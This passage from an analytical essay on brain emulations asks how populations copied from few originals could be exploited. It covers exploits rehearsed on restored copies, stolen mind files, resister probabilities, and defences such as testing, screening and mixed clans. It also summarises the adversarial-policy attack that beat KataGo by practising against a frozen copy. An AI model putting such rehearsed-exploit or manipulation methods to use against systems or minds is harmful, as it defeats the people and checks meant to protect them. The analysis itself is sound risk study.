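Only the second part shrinks as the number of originals grows. In the hypothetical population described earlier, where a tenth of situations defeat 60% of people and the rest defeat 2%, the standard deviation of the loss is 27 percentage points with one original, 19 with ten and 17 with a very large number. With ten originals, most of the uncertainty is about whether the situation is one of the hard ones, so the loss would vary only slightly less among eight billion different people than among copies of ten.

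Losing everyone once is worse than losing a tenth of the population ten times, because survivors can rebuild. Ems could rebuild their numbers quickly by copying whoever was left, but copying would not restore the variety lost with each original. Suppose ten hazards strike in turn, and each has a 10% chance of killing all the copies of any given original, independently of the other originals. A population copied from one person has a 35% chance of surviving all ten hazards. If the population is copied from ten people, there is a 98.6% chance that at least one person's copies survive, but on average only three or four of the ten people would still have copies.

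Backups could also restore the lost originals. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experienced time. But a restored em would still have the same weakness, so somebody would need to repair it or remove the hazard before switching the em on.

### The best of twenty exploits

An attacker can do much better than chance. Suppose he has 20 exploits, each of which works on 10% of people, and falling for one makes a person no more likely to fall for another. He tests them privately on copies of the originals, then sends the whole population the one that worked on the most copies.

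Rehearsal doesn't help the attacker against a very large population of different people, because every exploit works on 10% of them. Against copies of one person, he succeeds if any of the 20 exploits works on that person, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With ten originals, an exploit works on one of them on average, but some work on more by chance, and the attacker keeps the one that works on the most. If *F*(*m*) is the chance that a given exploit works on no more than *m* originals, the chance that the best of 20 works on no more than *m* is *F*(*m*)²⁰. Using this formula for each value of *m*, the best exploit works on an average of three of the ten originals.

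The last column of the table adds one more exploit, which works on 60% of all humans.

| Originals | Average loss to the best of 20 | Average loss with the stronger exploit added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 30% | 60% |
| 100 | 16% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 60% |
| Very many | 10% | 60% |

With only weak exploits available, copies of one person lose almost nine times as much as a varied population. When the stronger exploit is added, they lose about 1.6 times as much, and copies of ten people lose no more than the varied population. So the more deep weaknesses humans share, the closer copies come to being no worse off than humanity, but only because humanity is worse off.

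An attacker would fool, on average, the share of a population of copies of one random person that equals the share of people who would fall for at least one of the attacker's exploits, while a varied population would lose only the share who would fall for the strongest one. In the San Diego phishing tests, these shares were 56% and 31%. An attacker who had rehearsed the whole series of emails on a copy of one random employee would have had about a 56% chance of finding one that worked. On these figures, a hospital staffed by copies of one person would be not quite twice as vulnerable as the real one. Even that may be too high, because some clicks depended on the day, and a copy in a better mood might not click.

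The 88% is also too high if people who fall for one exploit are more likely to fall for others. Scores on different biases correlate at up to about 0.2. With a correlation of 0.2 and the beta curve used earlier for ten exploits, at least one of 20 exploits would work on a randomly chosen original 54% of the time. That is still more than five times the loss of the varied population.

The table understates one vulnerability of a population copied from a thousand originals, because it assumes that the attacker sends everyone the same message. If he had a copy of each original, he could find out which exploit works on which clan and tailor his messages accordingly. He would then succeed against 88% of the population, however many originals it had. Strangers are vulnerable to tailoring too, but an attacker can learn which exploit works on a stranger only by guessing from a profile or by trying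 it on that person. For a clan of a billion people, one successful rehearsal on a copy identifies an exploit that works on all of them, and Hanson expects large clans to be so familiar that each goes by a single name, such as "John".

### Rehearsing on a copy

A swindler could practise repeatedly on a copy by restarting it from a saved file before each attempt, because the copy, unlike a human victim, would not remember the earlier ones. The other copies would not know that anyone was practising on one of them.

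Attackers could get such a file in several ways. Hanson writes that some ems would let anyone copy and run them, while most would fear mind-theft because it could expose their secrets or lead to torture and slavery. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone could copy, imprison and manipulate a digital mind entirely inside one computer, unseen from outside. They also point out that an attacker would have more to gain than in an ordinary war, because killing a country's people destroys its economy, while hacking or replacing a digital population leaves the computers for the conqueror to use.

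How easily thieves could get such files depends on computer security. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the risks of emulation depend heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in that field. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily steal it. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

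Private rehearsal has been measured in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacking program practiced against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting stronger than any human player. It plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, but it had learned to lure KataGo into blunders, such as letting the attacker capture a large ring of KataGo's stones.

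Thinking longer helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions before each move. This weakens the hope that a mind could reason its way out of a rehearsed trap. However, a Go program can't consider whether its opponent is setting a trap, while a human player who kept losing rings of stones to a weak opponent would soon become suspicious.

The Go attack also suggests that even a thousand different originals might share weaknesses. Without further training, the attacking program won games against other very strong programs built by different teams. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat many such programs consistently. An attacker who had only one clan's file and rehearsed on it might therefore find weaknesses that other clans share.

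Hanson describes a custom that could protect ems from surprise attacks. They would agree to spend some time in simulations indistinguishable from reality, partly so that others could test them. An em that met something strange would then suspect a test and behave with special care. This would work well against a swindler, unless the swindler had the em's file and could practise on a copy with the same suspicions, keeping only the approaches that got past them.

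### Who is left

Average losses don't show whether anybody remains to notice the mistake. Suppose an exploit works on 95% of people, and all copies of a person respond alike. In a varied population of eight billion, 400 million people resist. In a population copied from *k* randomly chosen people, the chance that nobody resists is 0.95^*k*. The table gives that chance for this exploit and for a stronger one that only one person in a thousand resists.

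| Originals | Nobody resists, if 5% of people would | Nobody resists, if 0.1% of people would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 37% |

If 5% of people would resist an exploit, a population of copies needs 90 originals to bring the chance of having no resister below 1%, and about 4,600 if only one in a thousand would resist. Hanson's thousand originals would therefore protect the population well against most exploits but poorly against the strongest. Eight billion different people would include about eight million resisters even at that lower rate.

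Resisters can also protect others, since one dissenter in a room can keep many people from going along with an error, as in Asch's experiments. If 5% of people resist and are scattered among the rest, a group of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. Resisters may also see at once what everyone else has missed. The Go amateurs would have lost badly to KataGo, yet they beat the program that beat it.

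In a population copied from ten people, the resisters would usually all belong to one clan. That clan would be a tenth of the population, large enough to be heard, and it could replace its losses within days by making more copies. But the other clans might see a warning that came only from that clan as a scheme to benefit its own members. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, bad enough to make ems wary of experts.

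Copies do not always respond alike, so some members of a clan might resist an exploit that works on others. Suppose that each person has their own chance of falling for it, averaging 95%, and that two copies' responses correlate at 0.5, roughly the correlation between one person's results on a bias test taken twice. With the beta curve, the chance that no copy resists is 69% for a thousand copies of one person and 34% for a billion. These figures depend on the extreme end of the curve, for which nobody has data, but they suggest that ordinary differences in mood and experience could matter a great deal in a very large clan.

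Some uses of copies would remove those differences on purpose. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a government that copies one saved mind billions of times to staff its army, civil service and police. After a short period of work, each copy is replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state, so that its loyalties never drift. Shulman notes that this force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship. Nobody in it would have a year's unusual experience to draw on. An exploit that worked on the saved state would work on nearly the whole police force, and would keep working after every replacement.

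### Testing, repair and keeping copies apart

The defenders of a population of copies would have advantages that humanity lacks, such as choosing whom to copy. If the 20 exploits were unrelated and each worked on 10% of people, about 12% of people would resist them all, so an employer who tested a hundred candidates would find about a dozen. None of the 20 would work on a population copied from those people.

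An attacker who knew this would look for new exploits, so the value of testing depends on whether resistance to one exploit predicts resistance to others. If exploits are unrelated, passing the tests doesn't make someone any more likely to resist the next one. If they correlate at 0.2, someone who has resisted 20 exploits has on average only a 1.7% chance of falling for another, compared with 10% for a random person. Copies of that person would be much safer than humanity against an exploit that nobody had rehearsed. But an attacker who rehearsed 20 new exploits on one copy would have a 22% chance of finding one that worked on them all. That is well below the 54% chance for copies of an untested person, but still above the 10% of a varied population that would fall for an exploit.

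Copies could be tested much more thoroughly than people. Shulman describes putting them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the emulation software directly. Alexander notes that researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one subject and reload any that came to harm. This leaves open whether anyone has the right to do that to a mind. Attackers could use the same methods, but defenders could start earlier and work in the open.

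A fix that works for one copy should work for all the others who still have the weakness. The San Diego hospital's phishing training made little difference, and its designers could not try a thousand versions on the same employee. Shulman imagines experimenters doing this with emulations by giving thousands or millions of copies different lessons and keeping whatever worked best. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* estimates that a clan of clones could run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of equal quality as an organisation that studied the same number of ordinary people.

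The same essay points out that a repair found this way may work only for the clan that found it. Its joking example is a cure for cancer "in Mikes". Clans would also have reason to keep their repairs secret from competitors. People already benefit from common repairs for the weaknesses that all humans share. The artificial horizon, for example, works for every pilot because every pilot's inner ear fails in the same way. Copies would gain most from shared repairs for weaknesses peculiar to their original, which are also the weaknesses where copying does the most harm.

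The Go experiments show how repair can go wrong. Wang and colleagues' first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game early, when it was behind on points under the rules in use. They added a rule that stopped it from doing so, which barely weakened it, since the repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and the attacker learned the trick with the rings of stones. Later versions of KataGo trained against that attack but still had the underlying weakness.

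Defenders could also keep copies apart, so that a message reached only some of them at first. Clans could go further and have a few copies screen messages for the rest. If one copy in a hundred read every message a day before the others, an exploit that took effect at once would harm only 1% of the clan, and the rest would be warned. A human screener is much less useful, because what fools one person may not fool the next. Screening fails against an exploit that takes months to show its effects, or one that leaves its victims content.

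Exploits that leave their victims content would be a particular problem for an arrangement that Hanson calls a safe. Copies of two ems go into a sealed room, one shows the other secret evidence, and only a yes or no comes out. The em whose copy saw the evidence can trust the answer because the copy judges as it would. But if the evidence were an exploit that worked on that em, the copy would fall for it and answer yes, and the em outside would act on the advice because it came from its own copy.

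Mixing clans makes it less likely that one exploit will work on a whole team. Shulman proposes that rival powers police their treaties with joint teams that include copies from every side, each able to raise the alarm independently. An exploit that works on 10% of people would work on all three members of such a team 0.1% of the time if they came from three originals, and 10% of the time if they came from one. An exploit that works on 60% of people would work on all three 22% of the time even if they came from three originals. Firms would have a similar reason to mix clans, and Hanson expects work teams to combine different styles of thinking anyway.

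Any of these defences would work better if minds had few weaknesses. Suppose defenders find and repair 90% of an original's weaknesses, while attackers independently find half of them. Each weakness then has a 5% chance of being known to the attackers and still open. If the original has three weaknesses, the attackers have a way in 14% of the time. If it has a hundred, they have one 99% of the time, and the defenders would have to find and repair 99.7% of the weaknesses to bring the risk back to 14%. If human minds have only a few weaknesses, as Wei Dai once thought, careful testing could make copies of a well-chosen person safer than humanity is now. If people behave badly in most unfamiliar situations, as he later suspected, an attacker with a stolen file and enough time would almost always find a way in.
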